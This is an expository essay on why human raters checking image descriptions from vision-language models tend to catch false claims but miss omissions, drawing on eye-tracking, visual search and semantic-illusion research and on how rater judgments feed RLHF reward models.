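# Text-guided attention and missed omissions when people check image descriptions

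## What does checking an image description involve, and what can be missed?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It is often used to describe pictures. The description, or caption, can run from one sentence to several hundred words. Screen readers speak these descriptions aloud to blind and low-vision people, and developers generate them in bulk to train other models.

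An image description can fail its reader by contradicting the picture or by leaving out something the reader needed. The people who check descriptions, known as raters or annotators, often have to catch both kinds of error, but they may not catch both equally well. Someone who has just read that a red kettle stands by the window knows what to look for and roughly where, but that sentence doesn't help them notice things elsewhere in the kitchen that the description left out.

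### The rater's jobs

Raters do four common jobs, and many projects combine them.

The simplest way to check a description is to score it. A rater looks at the image, reads the description and gives it a single score or separate scores for different qualities. For example, *AGIC* (Sai Teja, Urlana and Mishra, 2025) reports human scores from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and relevance on a sample of 50 captions.

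Many projects prefer to have raters choose between two descriptions of the same image, since people find it easier to pick the better of two long texts than to score either one. For *CapArena* (2025), graduate students compared detailed descriptions from competing models in this way. Raters for *MONET* (2026) could also answer that both captions were good or that neither was accurate, and were instructed to be wary of longer captions, which may sound detailed and still include fabrications.

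A third job is marking, in which the rater highlights each stretch of text that the image does not support. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had three people mark each of 20,000 short texts about images. The raters labelled each highlighted span as an invention, a mischaracterisation, a misreading of visible text, a miscount or something else.

Finally, raters correct drafts. For *RLHF-V* (2023), they rewrote the false segments of model-written responses, on average between two and three per response. For *ImageInWords* (2024), annotators fixed the errors in a machine-written draft and also added details it lacked.

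These jobs differ in how thoroughly the rater must examine the image. A rater can mark every false span correctly without considering what the text leaves out, but has to consider it to score completeness or extend a draft.

### How the judgments train a model

Raters' judgments can also affect descriptions they never see, because developers train models on those judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters rank several outputs for the same input, and developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which can score outputs that no human has read. Developers then adjust the original model to produce outputs that score higher. *MSRL* (2026) describes the same method for models that handle images and identifies the shortage of good human comparisons as the main bottleneck.

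The standard training rule for the reward model is short enough to give in full. Take an input $x$ (here an image and a request), a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Training minimises the average, over all such pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w \mid x) - r(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred response's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. In this basic form the rule uses nothing from the rater except which response won. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, who state the rule, think this wastes information and add written critiques to it. Their data give an idea of the labour involved: more than 50 annotators worked for two months to produce over 120,000 comparison pairs, and a single long item, typically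 a detailed caption or complex description, took more than eight minutes on average. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs.

Video descriptions are longer than image descriptions and harder to check. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts a caption, a trained annotator writes a critique explaining what is wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model revises the caption. If the revision still falls short, the annotator amends the critique. The draft, the critique and the final caption form a triplet, with the final caption treated as better than the draft. Of about 20,000 triplets, 5,000 were kept for testing and the rest were used to train an open model to write, score and criticise captions. If an annotator overlooks an omission in the draft, the final caption is likely to have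 the same omission.

### False statements and omissions

It helps to break a description into claims, which are single checkable statements such as "the kettle is red". A false statement is a claim that the image contradicts or does not support. Researchers often call this a hallucination, or an error of commission. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to count a factual claim as a hallucination if nobody could verify it from the picture, but not to count a hedged phrase such as "it looks like".

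An omission is something visible that the description should mention for its purpose but does not.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a kitchen, and someone who knows what the reader needs has listed 20 facts worth stating about it. A model's description makes ten claims, of which eight are right and two are wrong. It says the kettle is red when it is blue, and that there are three cups on the table when there are four. The description also omits ten of the 20 facts, including that a pan on the stove is smoking.

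Two ratios summarise this. Precision is the share of the description's claims that are true, here 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Recall is the share of the facts worth stating that the description states correctly, here 8 out of 20, or 0.4. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, write the same idea with sets. If $\mathcal{B}_x$ is the set of facts in the image and $\mathcal{B}_y$ the set of facts in the caption, then

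$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_x \cap \mathcal{B}_y|}{|\mathcal{B}_x|}, \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_x \cap \mathcal{B}_y|}{|\mathcal{B}_y|}.$$

Completeness is recall and correctness is precision. They have the same numerator but different denominators. *CAPability* (2025), a benchmark for captions, starts from a fixed set of annotated visual elements. It computes recall over all of them, but drops the elements that a caption misses before computing precision. For the kitchen, this gives a recall of 8/20 and a precision of 8/(20 − 10), the same values as before. Because the precision calculation excludes missed elements, the number of missing facts does not affect it.

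Different repairs move the two ratios by very different amounts:

| Version of the kitchen description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 8/10 = 0.8 | 8/20 = 0.4 |
| Both false claims deleted | 8/8 = 1.0 | 8/20 = 0.4 |
| Both false claims corrected | 10/10 = 1.0 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Ten true but pointless claims added | 18/20 = 0.9 | 8/20 = 0.4 |
| The ten omitted facts added, errors left in | 18/20 = 0.9 | 18/20 = 0.9 |

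A description with perfect precision can still leave out half of what matters, and only the last version mentions the smoking pan. The table also gives every fact equal weight, which no reader would do. Most people would rather know about the pan than about the kettle's colour and all four cups.

Each of the two wrong claims can be counted as one error or two. Calling the kettle red lowers the description's precision, and it can also lower recall, since the kettle's true colour is one of the 20 facts. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *PoSh*, counted such mistakes once. They told their raters to correct narrow mistakes in their heads before looking for omissions, so a model that calls a woman a man loses precision but not recall. By that convention, the kitchen description covers 10 of the 20 facts and its recall is 0.5. Either convention works, but figures from projects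 that count differently are hard to compare.

The example deliberately emphasises omissions because they outnumber other errors in the few available counts. Sai Teja and colleagues manually checked captions from their own system and found 12 omissions and 7 hallucinations for one set of photographs, and 14 omissions and 11 hallucinations for another. These are small numbers from a single system. Ananthram and colleagues had art history students judge descriptions of artworks by four models and found that most of the models made few mistakes, but all of them omitted a great deal. The best model, GPT-4o, covered 50.1% of the visual information in descriptions that museum experts had written for accessibility. That is a demanding standard, and the models date from 2024, so current models probably cover more.

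### Two directions of checking

A rater can find false statements in an image description by reading each claim, locating the relevant part of the image, and deciding whether the claim is true. The text supplies the list of things to check, so if it makes ten claims, the rater knows the work is finished after ten checks.

To find omissions, a rater has to go from the image to the text, picking out each thing in the picture worth stating and checking whether the description includes it. Nobody supplies a list of these things, so the rater has to make one by looking. The rater can't know when that list is complete, because finding nine of the ten omissions in the kitchen feels much the same as finding all ten.

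Checking a description for omissions can't replace checking it for false claims, or vice versa. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) makes this point about an automatic judge that is given the name of one object in the image, such as "stain", and checks whether a caption mentions it. A "no" means only that the caption left the object out, so the judge's scores don't measure hallucination. If they were used that way, wordy captions would seem more truthful just because they mention more objects.

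Attempts to automate the two checks show how unequal they are. Tang and colleagues concede that neither of their fact sets can be observed directly, so both need a substitute. For the caption, they split the text into small claims and have a model compare each one with the image. The image has no text to split, so they have several different models propose questions about it, then filter out the poor and repetitive ones, leaving about ten per image. The completeness score misses anything that none of the models' questions covered. Ananthram and colleagues solved the same problem for human raters by giving them an expert's description alongside the model's. The raters marked omissions by highlighting passages in the expert text that had no counterpart in the model's text. This works because the expert has already done the image-to-text part, which a rater with only a picture and a caption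 would have to do alone.

Even someone who notices everything in an image can't list what its description should include without knowing what the description is for. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) reports earlier research in which blind and low-vision people considered the same images in different settings, such as a news site or a shopping site. They wanted some details everywhere, including who the people were and what kind of place it was, but other details, such as hair colour, only in some settings. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) give the example "A car is parked on the right side of the street", which may satisfy a sighted reader, but a blind pedestrian has to get past the car. Their pilot study had only six participants, who asked for concrete directions and for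 distances in metres or steps.

The list of 20 facts about the kitchen depends on what the description is for. The smoking pan matters most to a blind person about to walk into the room, while the length of the worktop matters more in an estate agent's listing. Changing the purpose therefore changes the recall of the same description, but its precision stays at 0.8. A rater who has no guidance on purpose has to guess which facts to count in the denominator of recall. Cen and colleagues examined eight widely used video-caption datasets and found that most gave annotators no detailed policy on what to describe, and that the captions often left out things like camera shake and changes of focus.

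A rater who works from text to image and checks all ten claims against the kitchen photograph without error will find both false ones, the kettle's colour and the number of cups, but none of the ten omissions. More care would not help, because the rater has already checked everything in the text. The only claims that can expose an omission are those that rule something out. If the description had included "nothing is on the stove", checking that claim would have revealed the pan. Descriptions mostly list what is there, so a rater can't count on this.

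A real rater is less single-minded and may well notice smoke while counting cups. How often that happens is an empirical question. The main hypothesis is that reading the description makes raters check its claims against the image and neglect to look for things it leaves out.

The hypothesis is that raters who are asked to check for completeness miss omissions partly because of the text they read. Raters can also miss omissions for other reasons. Sometimes nobody asked them to look for any. Mickus and colleagues state explicitly that their scheme covers correctness and not coverage, so an annotator who ignored a smoking pan would have followed their rules. Some omissions are also hard to see, with or without a caption. The hypothesis predicts that people who read the kitchen description first will report fewer of the ten missing facts than people who first look at the photograph alone and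 write down what matters.

Some evidence seems to point the other way. *ImageInWords* reports that annotators work faster and produce better descriptions when they read and extend an existing text, and Cen and colleagues say that their captions became more complete when annotators switched from writing from scratch to criticising drafts. But a finished caption can be fuller because the draft was already full, or because annotators had labelled the easily missed features beforehand, as they did in the video project. Neither result shows how many of a draft's own gaps the annotators noticed. No controlled experiment seems to have varied the caption and counted the omissions that raters then missed, so most of the evidence on the hypothesis has to come from related tasks in which people look at a scene with some words, a target or a machine's finding already in mind.

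## How does a sentence direct the eyes across a picture?

In one of the best-studied tasks related to caption checking, people look at a picture while they hear or read a sentence about it, and an eye tracker records where they look. The experiments below show how quickly a few words can move a person's gaze, and the hypothesis about raters starts from that finding. None of the experiments asked anyone to find an omission.

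### Why it matters where the eyes land

People look at a picture in a series of fixations, pauses of roughly a quarter to a third of a second, separated by rapid jumps called saccades. They see fine detail only within about one degree of the point they are fixating. From 57 centimetres away, one degree covers about one centimetre, so the sharpest region is about half a percent of the area of a picture 30 centimetres wide and 20 high. A glance is still enough to recognise a kitchen, and a rater looking at the kettle can probably tell that there is a stove off to one side, but may need another fixation to see that the pan on it is smoking.

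In *The Role of Fixation Position in Detecting Scene Changes Across Saccades* (1999), Henderson and Hollingworth deleted or rotated an object in a colour picture during a viewer's saccade. Viewers missed many of the changes, even though they knew that objects might change and had been told to memorise the details of each scene. They generally detected more changes when their eyes had been fixated near the object just before the change or landed near it just after. They sometimes noticed a missed change later, when their eyes returned to the spot.

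Hollingworth, Schrock and Henderson found in *Change detection in the flicker paradigm* that viewers who could look around a scene detected changes faster, more accurately and with fewer false alarms than viewers who had to keep their gaze on the centre.

Changes are harder to catch than omissions in one respect, because the viewer has to compare the picture with a memory of how it looked a moment ago, while a rater's picture stays the same. But a rater who never looks near the stove can miss an omission there, just as a viewer looking at the far side of the scene can miss a change.

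Looking in the right place doesn't guarantee that viewers will report a change either. A later study by Henderson and Hollingworth, *Eye movements and visual memory*, found that viewers' gazes lasted longer on trials where an object had changed but they didn't report it. They had apparently registered something about the change, but not enough to mention it.

### Looking at what the words name

The standard method for studying gaze and speech is the visual world paradigm, which Tanenhaus and colleagues established in 1995. A person views a scene and listens to a sentence while a camera follows their eyes. In *Incremental Effects of Mismatch during Picture-Sentence Integration*, Knoeferle and Crocker (2005) summarise the basic finding that people look at an object shortly after a word in the sentence identifies it, without waiting for the sentence to end.

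Altmann and Kamide (1999) found that listeners can look towards an object before they hear its name. Suppose the picture shows a man, a woman, a cake and a newspaper, and the sentence is "The man will eat the cake". On hearing "eat", listeners start looking towards the cake, because it is the only edible thing there. If the verb is "move", they don't favour the cake early, because the newspaper is movable too. In a 2004 experiment with similar material, Altmann removed the picture before the sentence began, and people's eyes still went to the part of the blank screen where the cake had been.

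It is easy to anticipate which object a sentence will name when the picture is a clip-art scene with four objects. In *Anticipation in Real-World Scenes*, Coco, Keller and Malcolm tested whether people also do this with photographs, and what they do when the object isn't there. They made two versions of each of 24 photographic scenes. In one scene, a man was near a table that either had a sandwich on it or didn't. Twenty-four students saw the scenes while they heard sentences such as "The man ate the sandwich" or "The man removed the sandwich". The researchers counted looks to the table between the start of the verb and the start of the noun, which were about 0.7 seconds apart on average.

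Looks to the table rose faster after "ate" than after "removed". They did so whether or not there was a sandwich on it, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two versions in how the effect developed. (With 24 participants, a modest difference could have escaped them.)

Coco and colleagues had another group complete the sentence fragments to test whether "ate" simply made people think of tables. When the sandwich or its equivalent was missing from the picture, people still supplied the intended noun 43% of the time after a specific verb such as "ate", against 6% after a vague one such as "removed". The verb made no reliable difference to how often they supplied the word for the surrounding region, such as "table". So listeners seem to have been expecting a sandwich and looking where a sandwich would be. In a second experiment, other students studied each scene for five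 seconds and heard the sentence a second after the scene vanished. Their eye movements on the blank screen followed the same pattern.

Coco and colleagues explain this with the Contextual Guidance Model, which Torralba and colleagues had developed for people searching for objects. In outline, the priority of a location $X$ is a product of two terms:

$$\text{priority}(X) \propto S(X)\, p(X \mid O, G)$$

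Here $S(X)$ is saliency, or how much location $X$ stands out visually, and $p(X \mid O, G)$ is the probability of location $X$ given the object $O$ the viewer is looking for and the scene type $G$. The second term does not require the object to be present.

In the kitchen photograph from the previous section, the claim about three cups makes $O$ a cup, so the table and worktop become likely places to look. The stove gets a low value in the second term because cups rarely stand on stoves, but it can still attract a look through the first term if the smoke is thick enough to stand out. On this account, raters checking claims should find conspicuous omissions more often than inconspicuous ones, and omissions near the named objects more often than remote ones. This is only a prediction about raters, extrapolated from an experiment in which people listened to sentences and answered occasional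 questions.

The model also suggests that a false statement can direct gaze about as well as a true one. If a description mentions a toaster that isn't in the picture, a rater will probably look along the worktop where a toaster would be. This search helps the rater catch the false statement if they notice that the toaster is absent, but it also uses up fixations that could have gone elsewhere.

A sentence can even direct the eyes to a place where the picture doesn't show the object. Altmann and Kamide (2009), in *Discourse-mediation of the mapping between language and the visual world*, showed people a picture of a woman, an empty table, and a wine glass and bottle on the floor. Some heard that the woman would put the glass on the table, and others heard that she was too lazy to. Both groups then heard that she would pour wine into the glass. The first group's eye movements reflected the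 glass's new position on the table, although the picture still showed it on the floor. These listeners had no reason to treat the sentence as a mistake, since it described what would happen next. Raters checking an image description do have a reason to treat a mismatch as a mistake, but they start with the same habit of looking where the words direct them.

### Judging whether a sentence is true

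Listeners in most of these experiments only had to understand the sentence. Underwood, Jebbett and Roberts (2004), in *Inspecting pictures for information to verify a sentence*, studied a task closer to a rater's job. They gave people photographs of real scenes with written captions, asked whether each caption was true of its photograph, and tracked their eye movements.

In the first experiment, the caption and photograph appeared together. Knoeferle and Crocker report that people took longer to respond, looked for longer and made more fixations when the two didn't match. In the second experiment, either the sentence or the picture came first. People responded faster and had shorter total inspection times when the sentence came first. Mismatches no longer increased response times or the total time spent on the sentence.

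The paper's subtitle contrasts "general encoding" with "focused search", which suggests a reason for the speed advantage. Someone who sees the photograph first has to take in anything the sentence might mention, while someone who has read the sentence can look for the part that shows whether it is true. But speed at verifying one sentence is weak evidence of what else the person saw. If the sentence-first viewers took in less of the rest of the photograph, their true/false answers would not show it.

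Accuracy in the second experiment was 83.6% for matching pairs and 79.2% for mismatching ones, with no reliable difference between them. People wrongly accepted about one false caption in five, even though they had only a single sentence to check. They also rejected about one true caption in six, so some errors may be disagreements about what a caption meant or what a photograph showed. Even so, we cannot assume that raters check text against an image perfectly.

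Knoeferle and Crocker suspected that the slowdown from mismatches had disappeared because the measure was too coarse. Underwood and colleagues had reported reading times only for whole sentences. Knoeferle and Crocker showed 36 German speakers a clip-art scene, such as a granny filming a businessman, and then a sentence that matched it or didn't. The participants did not have to judge whether the sentence was true. Total reading time again showed no effect of a mismatch, but readers spent longer on the verb when the action it described was missing from the scene or had the roles reversed.

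This result fits an older theory of verification by Carpenter and Just (1975), in which people mentally represent the parts of the sentence and the picture, then compare corresponding parts one by one. This process checks the text against the image, so it can determine whether a sentence is true but can't reveal an omission.

### Does extra time take the eyes away from the text?

When people check a sentence against a picture, their eyes sometimes move against the order of the words. Burigo and Knoeferle (2015), in *Visual Attention during Spatial Language Comprehension*, studied these eye movements with sentences such as "The box is above the sausage". Each display showed three objects in a column, for example a box, a sausage and a walnut that the sentence didn't mention. A viewer who follows the word order looks from the box to the sausage. But in one model of how people understand "above",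 attention moves the other way, from the sausage, which is the reference point, to the box.

The researchers ran four experiments with 32 students in each. They counted how often the students looked back at the first-named object after hearing the preposition and looking at the second-named one.

| What people had to do | Trials with a look back | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the sentence as fast as possible | 21.8% | 3.1% |
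| Judge it after the sentence ended | 91% | 2.9% |
| Just listen | 27.9% | no judgment |
| Judge fast, with objects vanishing from the screen | 1.2% | 4.25% |

In the last experiment, objects disappeared depending on where the person was looking. On half of the critical trials, the first-named object vanished once the person looked away from it, which removed the incentive to look back. People were no slower or less accurate on those trials than when the second-named object vanished.

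Gaze mostly followed the sentence, and people routinely looked back only when they had extra time. Burigo and Knoeferle suggest that people used this time to double-check. Looking back made no visible difference to accuracy, but error rates of around 3% left little room for improvement. The researchers acknowledge that looking back might help in harder tasks.

The students in the second experiment used at least some of their spare time to look again at a box that the sentence had already named. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since the only unmentioned object was a walnut on a white background, and nobody had been asked to say anything about it. A busy kitchen offers many more distractions. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that slowing raters down will make them look at what the text leaves out.

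### Looked at but not described

Unlike people checking a description, caption writers look at the picture before choosing their words, so tracking their gaze can show how much of what people look at ends up in a description.

In *Human Attention in Image Captioning*, He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019) asked five native English speakers to look at each of 1,000 images and describe it aloud in one sentence. They recorded the speakers' eye movements and voices at the same time, and each image took 6.79 seconds on average. They then matched the nouns in the sentences to labelled objects in the images.

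If a speaker described an object that was in the image, the probability that they had fixated it was 0.96. If they had fixated an object, the probability that they described it was only 0.44. To see what these numbers mean together, take 100 described objects. Speakers looked at 96 of them. Those 96 made up 44% of everything they looked at, which comes to about 218 objects, so roughly 122 objects got a look and no mention. (This treats the two averages as if they came from one pool of objects, so it is only approximate.)

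Speakers also looked longer at the objects they described, for an average of 1.68 seconds compared with 0.52 seconds for objects they didn't describe. A brief look at an object is therefore weak evidence that a speaker will describe it. The same caution applies to gaze records from other kinds of checking, such as radiologists reading scans.

The speakers probably noticed many of the 122 undescribed objects but judged them unimportant, since they had only one sentence for a whole image. The result still separates two ways a rater can miss the smoking pan. The rater may never look at the stove, or may look at it and not report the omission, either because the smoke didn't register or because it didn't seem worth mentioning. An eye tracker can identify the first kind of failure but can't determine what caused the second.

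He and colleagues also found that people describing images spread their gaze more widely than people who simply looked at them, whose gaze stayed closer to the centre. Time may explain part of this difference, because the people who simply looked had at most three seconds per image. If describing a picture does make people look more widely, a rater who only receives a finished description may lose that benefit.

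### From one sentence to a paragraph

Almost all the findings above come from single sentences, often spoken and often about a handful of objects, while raters often have to check whole paragraphs. Three differences seem likely to matter, and their effects don't all go in the same direction.

People can look at a picture while listening to a sentence, but they have to look away from it to read one. Ross and Kowler (2013), in *Eye movements while viewing narrated, captioned, and silent videos*, found that viewers spent more than 40% of their time reading the captions, even when a soundtrack gave them the same words. Viewers have to read video captions before they disappear, whereas a rater with a still image can divide the time differently. But unless raters take longer overall, reading a long paragraph still leaves them less time to look at the image. The spoken-sentence experiments don't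 show how raters divide their time, or whether they look back at the image after each claim, after each sentence or only at the end.

On the other hand, a long description names more things. A sentence about a kettle sends the eyes to one part of the kitchen, while ten claims about the kettle, cups, table, window and shelves could send them almost everywhere. A rater checking a claim about the oven door would be looking right beside the smoking pan. So a longer text could make some omissions easier to find even if the rater only checked claims. I expect this to help most with a missing detail of an object that the text mentions, and least with an object in a corner that no claim refers to.

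Finally, a rater may have instructions to check for completeness, which none of these participants had. Such a rater can finish reading the text, then ignore it and scan the picture from one side to the other. The experiments can't show whether the description still affects that scan, for instance by making the parts of the picture it covered seem like the important ones.

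## Why do checkers look for what would confirm a statement?

A rater can check the statement that a kettle is red by looking for a red kettle, by finding the kettle and seeing what colour it is, or by looking at everything on the worktop. Each method gives the right answer if completed, but each leads the rater to look at different parts of the picture. Experiments on visual search suggest that people tend to look first at the things that could make a statement true, even when looking at other things would settle the question sooner.

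### The search template

Psychologists explain this tendency with the search template, the mental specification of what a person is looking for. Someone looking for a red kettle keeps something like "red and kettle-shaped" in mind, and things in view that fit it get priority. *Terms of debate*, a set of consensus definitions for research on visual distraction, describes the template as both guiding attention towards likely candidates and serving as the standard for deciding whether a candidate is the target.

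Yu, Johal and Geng (2022), in *Visual search guidance uses coarser template information than target-match decisions*, argue that guiding attention requires less precision than deciding whether an object matches the target. A rater looking for a red kettle may therefore look at an orange one before rejecting it. Earlier evidence for this came from coloured circles, but *Do you know what you’re looking for?* reports similarly imprecise guidance for real-world objects. Researchers disagree about whether a template can combine features. If guidance works one feature at a time, as *The Guidance of Attentional Selectivity in Visual Search Is Always Feature‐Based* concludes, the rater may also glance at a red tea towel, but the template would not guide attention to a grey pan on the stove.

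### Eight letters and one question

An ordinary search task can't show whether people prefer confirming evidence. If people are asked whether a display contains a p, looking for the p is the best strategy because no other letter helps answer the question. Rajsic, Wilson and Pratt (2015), in *Confirmation bias in visual search*, designed a task in which people could also answer the question by looking at other letters.

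Each display was a ring of eight letters in two colours, such as blue and red. One letter was a p, and the others were b's, d's and q's. Students pressed one key if the p was blue and another if it wasn't. The p was equally likely to be either colour.

Suppose six letters are blue and two are red, and the question is whether the p is blue. The quick way to answer is to check the two red letters. If one of them is the p, the answer is no, and if neither is, the p must be blue. Someone who looks for a blue p may have to check all six blue letters before concluding that the p is red.

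The difference is easy to calculate for a person who inspects one letter at a time and stops as soon as they know the answer. With $m$ blue letters, searching the blue ones takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{m+1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot m=\frac{3m+1}{4}$$

inspections. The first term is for a blue p, which turns up about halfway through the blue letters on average. The second is for a red p, which the person can infer only after checking all $m$ of them.

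| Blue letters out of eight | Inspections if people search the blue letters | Inspections if people search the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 1.75 |

People who search for confirmation should therefore get steadily slower as the number of blue letters rises. People who search the smaller group should be slowest when there are four letters of each colour. People who ignore colour until they have found the p should take equally long however many letters are blue.

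Rajsic and colleagues ran five experiments with 12 students in each. In the first, the question changed after every 30 displays. Students took longer to respond when more letters were in the colour that the question named, and when the p was in the other colour. There was a hint of a curve in the results, which suggests that students sometimes searched the smaller group, but confirmatory search was the main pattern.

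The next two experiments varied how often students had to learn a new question. When the question changed before every display, each additional matching letter added 151 milliseconds on average. When it stayed the same for all 300 displays, each additional matching letter added 56 milliseconds. The bias remained, so practice with a template apparently made the search faster without changing what students looked for.

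In the fourth experiment, the researchers told students that the fastest method was to search whichever colour had fewer letters. They showed an example and repeated the explanation until the students picked a sensible letter to inspect first. The students still searched in a confirmatory way. Only five of the 12 said afterwards that they had used the recommended method, and the method students reported was not reliably related to the pattern of their response times.

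In the fifth experiment, giving students a one-second preview of the colours before the letters appeared reduced the bias but did not remove it. Ten of the 12 now said they had searched the smaller group, and they did speed up when the named colour was in the majority. But they made more errors as the number of matching items rose. Dividing accuracy by response time gives a rough rate of 1.17 correct answers per second with two matching items and 0.85 with six. Someone who always searched the smaller group should do equally well with either number.

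### What makes people search this way?

The instructions in these experiments displayed a patch of the named colour. Seeing blue might have drawn the students' eyes to blue things, in which case the result would have little bearing on reading a description. Rajsic, Taylor and Pratt (2017), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, ruled this out by asking the question in words, such as "Is the p on a red circle?", and finding the bias again.

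The bias largely disappeared when the question was whether the p was on a "non-red" circle. In a display of red and blue circles, this means the same as asking whether the p is on a blue one, but response times no longer rose reliably with the number of blue circles, though there were signs of a rise in the first half of each block. The bias also didn't appear when the question was whether the p was on a "colourful" circle and the circles were either grey or a mixture of colours. People could limit their search to the colourful circles when the task rewarded it, but the question alone didn't make them do so.

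Rajsic and colleagues conclude that people look for things that match a concrete feature named in the question, rather than for confirmation itself. The things that match are usually the ones that could confirm it. If raters work the same way, "the kettle is red" should direct a search much more strongly than "the kitchen is untidy", which names no particular feature. A negative claim such as "nothing is on the stove" still gives the rater somewhere to look, because it names the stove.

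Confirmatory search depends on the question being about the feature. In *More than a memory* (Rajsic and Pratt, 2017), one group of students had to say whether the p was a certain colour. Another group had to remember the colour for a memory test while they reported which side of the screen the p was on. In the second experiment, with 12 students per group, each additional matching letter slowed the first group by 63 to 84 milliseconds, depending on the colour of the p, and the second group by only 8 to 34. Keeping a colour in mind therefore produces little confirmatory search on its own. Both groups reported the p faster when it was in the remembered colour, which suggests that memory helped them recognise the p once they reached it. A rater who has read "red kettle" but has moved on to checking for omissions may be more like the second group.

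Response times are indirect evidence of where people look. Rajsic, Wilson and Pratt (2018), in *The price of information*, repeated the task with an eye tracker and found that students did look at more letters when more of them matched. Overall, students favoured the matching colour, but less so when most of the letters were that colour. With six matching letters, their looks were close to chance. They seem to have used a mixture of strategies rather than checking all six matching letters every time.

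Eye tracking also showed that people had looked at the p before 88% of their correct answers when it was in the named colour, but before only 64% when it wasn't. In many of the remaining 36%, they probably answered "no" because they hadn't found the p among the letters in that colour and inferred that it must be in the other one.

In further experiments, Rajsic and colleagues made each letter take more effort to inspect. A letter stayed hidden until the student looked directly at its circle or moved a mouse pointer over it. Students then began to favour the smaller group, most clearly with the mouse. In a final experiment, 18 students searched letters that disappeared behind a mask at regular intervals. Those who started with long interruptions searched the smaller group, and kept doing so when the interruptions became short. Students who started with short interruptions searched for confirmation.

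The researchers explain this as a trade-off. By earlier estimates, switching to a new template takes at least 200 milliseconds, long enough to inspect another letter. When a look takes almost no effort, working out where to look isn't worthwhile. The trade-off could also explain why advice alone had so little effect, since knowing the better method doesn't make it any easier to apply.

Walenchok, Goldinger and Hout (2020), in *The confirmation and prevalence biases in visual search reflect separate underlying processes*, found a stronger confirmation bias when the target usually had the colour given in the cue. Walenchok, in *Investigating the Relationship Between Visual Confirmation Bias and the Low-Prevalence Effect*, reports that people still favoured the cued colour when targets rarely had it, although they became more strategic when the search was laborious. By analogy, raters might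 look for confirmation more as models improve and most of the claims they check are true.

None of these experiments shows people missing things in photographs. The students answered about nine displays in ten correctly, and the bias mostly just slowed them by fractions of a second. Rajsic and colleagues caution that longer response times may include time spent planning the search or choosing a response. The students had nothing else to find once they knew the colour of the p, but a rater who has confirmed every claim may still have ten omissions to find. Whether the bias makes raters miss those omissions depends on whether they keep looking. The bias may also be weaker in photographs. In reasoning tasks, people rely less on matching the words of a rule when the materials are realistic, and Rajsic and colleagues recommend testing whether this also happens in visual search.

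### When does looking for support make sense?

Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that it is often efficient to test a hypothesis by looking where one would expect to find support for it. Rajsic and colleagues illustrate this approach, known as positive testing, with the hypothesis that if something is a cat, it meows. One way to test it is to find cats and listen to them. Another is to find things that don't meow and check that none of them is a cat. Either method could disprove the hypothesis by turning up a cat that doesn't meow, but the first takes less work because there are far fewer cats than things that don't meow.

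The same reasoning applies to most claims in a description. A rater checking whether the kettle is red should look at the kettle, which will show that the claim is false as easily as that it is true. The red letters in the experiments were informative only because every display contained exactly one p. A photograph of a kitchen may contain no toaster or several, so finding something else on the worktop doesn't show whether there is a toaster too. Rajsic and colleagues defend confirmatory search on the grounds that, outside such tasks, few things reliably indicate that a target is absent, so looking for the target itself is usually sensible.

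Positive testing fails when the hypothesis is too narrow. If all animals meowed, someone who tested only cats would get a meow every time and never discover the broader rule.

Claims that set a limit can seem true to a rater who looks only for what they mention. The kitchen description says that there are three cups on the table, when there are four. A rater who looks for three cups will find them, and each one seems to support the claim. Only a search for more cups can show that it is false. Similarly, finding the woman confirms only part of "The woman is alone", and the evidence against it would be elsewhere in the picture.

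The implicit claim that a description includes everything the reader needs has the same weakness. A rater who tests it by asking whether each fact in the text is true and useful checks the image only for what the text mentions, so every answer can be yes no matter how much the description leaves out.

### Why do near matches pass?

Even when raters look in the right place, they have to decide whether what they see fits the words, and people can be lenient about a partial fit. The best-known demonstration involves memory instead of pictures. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", most people answer "two", even if they know that Noah built the ark. Psychologists call this error a semantic illusion.

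Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, review research on the Moses illusion, in which people overlook a wrong detail in a question. Erickson and Mattson, who began this research, warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. People who knew the relevant facts still answered such questions as if they were correct 52.3% of the time, for example by saying "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. When participants in another experiment judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark" as true or false, errors fell to 26.5%. The illusion disappeared when the name was "Nixon".

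Politeness doesn't seem to explain why people miss the mistake. If they noticed it and ignored it to be helpful, they should find it easier to report the mistake than to overlook it. Reder and Kusbit found the opposite. Speckmann and Unkelbach let participants answer "can't say" to every question, but the 98 participants still gave the wrong answer to 49% of the distorted ones. Some of these errors may reflect ignorance, since a separate group of students could supply the correct names and terms only about 70% of the time. In the researchers' later experiments, paying participants according to their answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

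The leading explanation is partial matching, in which people compare some parts of a sentence with what they know and accept it if enough of them fit. Moses fits the ark story well because he is another major figure from the Bible, but Nixon doesn't fit at all. Something similar may happen in visual search. Daffron and Davis (2016), in *Target templates specify visual, not semantic, features to guide search*, found that the meaning of a target affected how people recognised individual items but not where their attention went. On that account, a rater checking for a "mug" could look straight at a cup and still accept it as a mug.

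Partial matching seems to predict that checkers will accept a wrong attribute of a visible object more easily than a mention of an object that isn't there. If the kettle is blue, "the red kettle by the window" still matches the object and its location, whereas if there is no toaster, "the toaster by the window" matches only the window.

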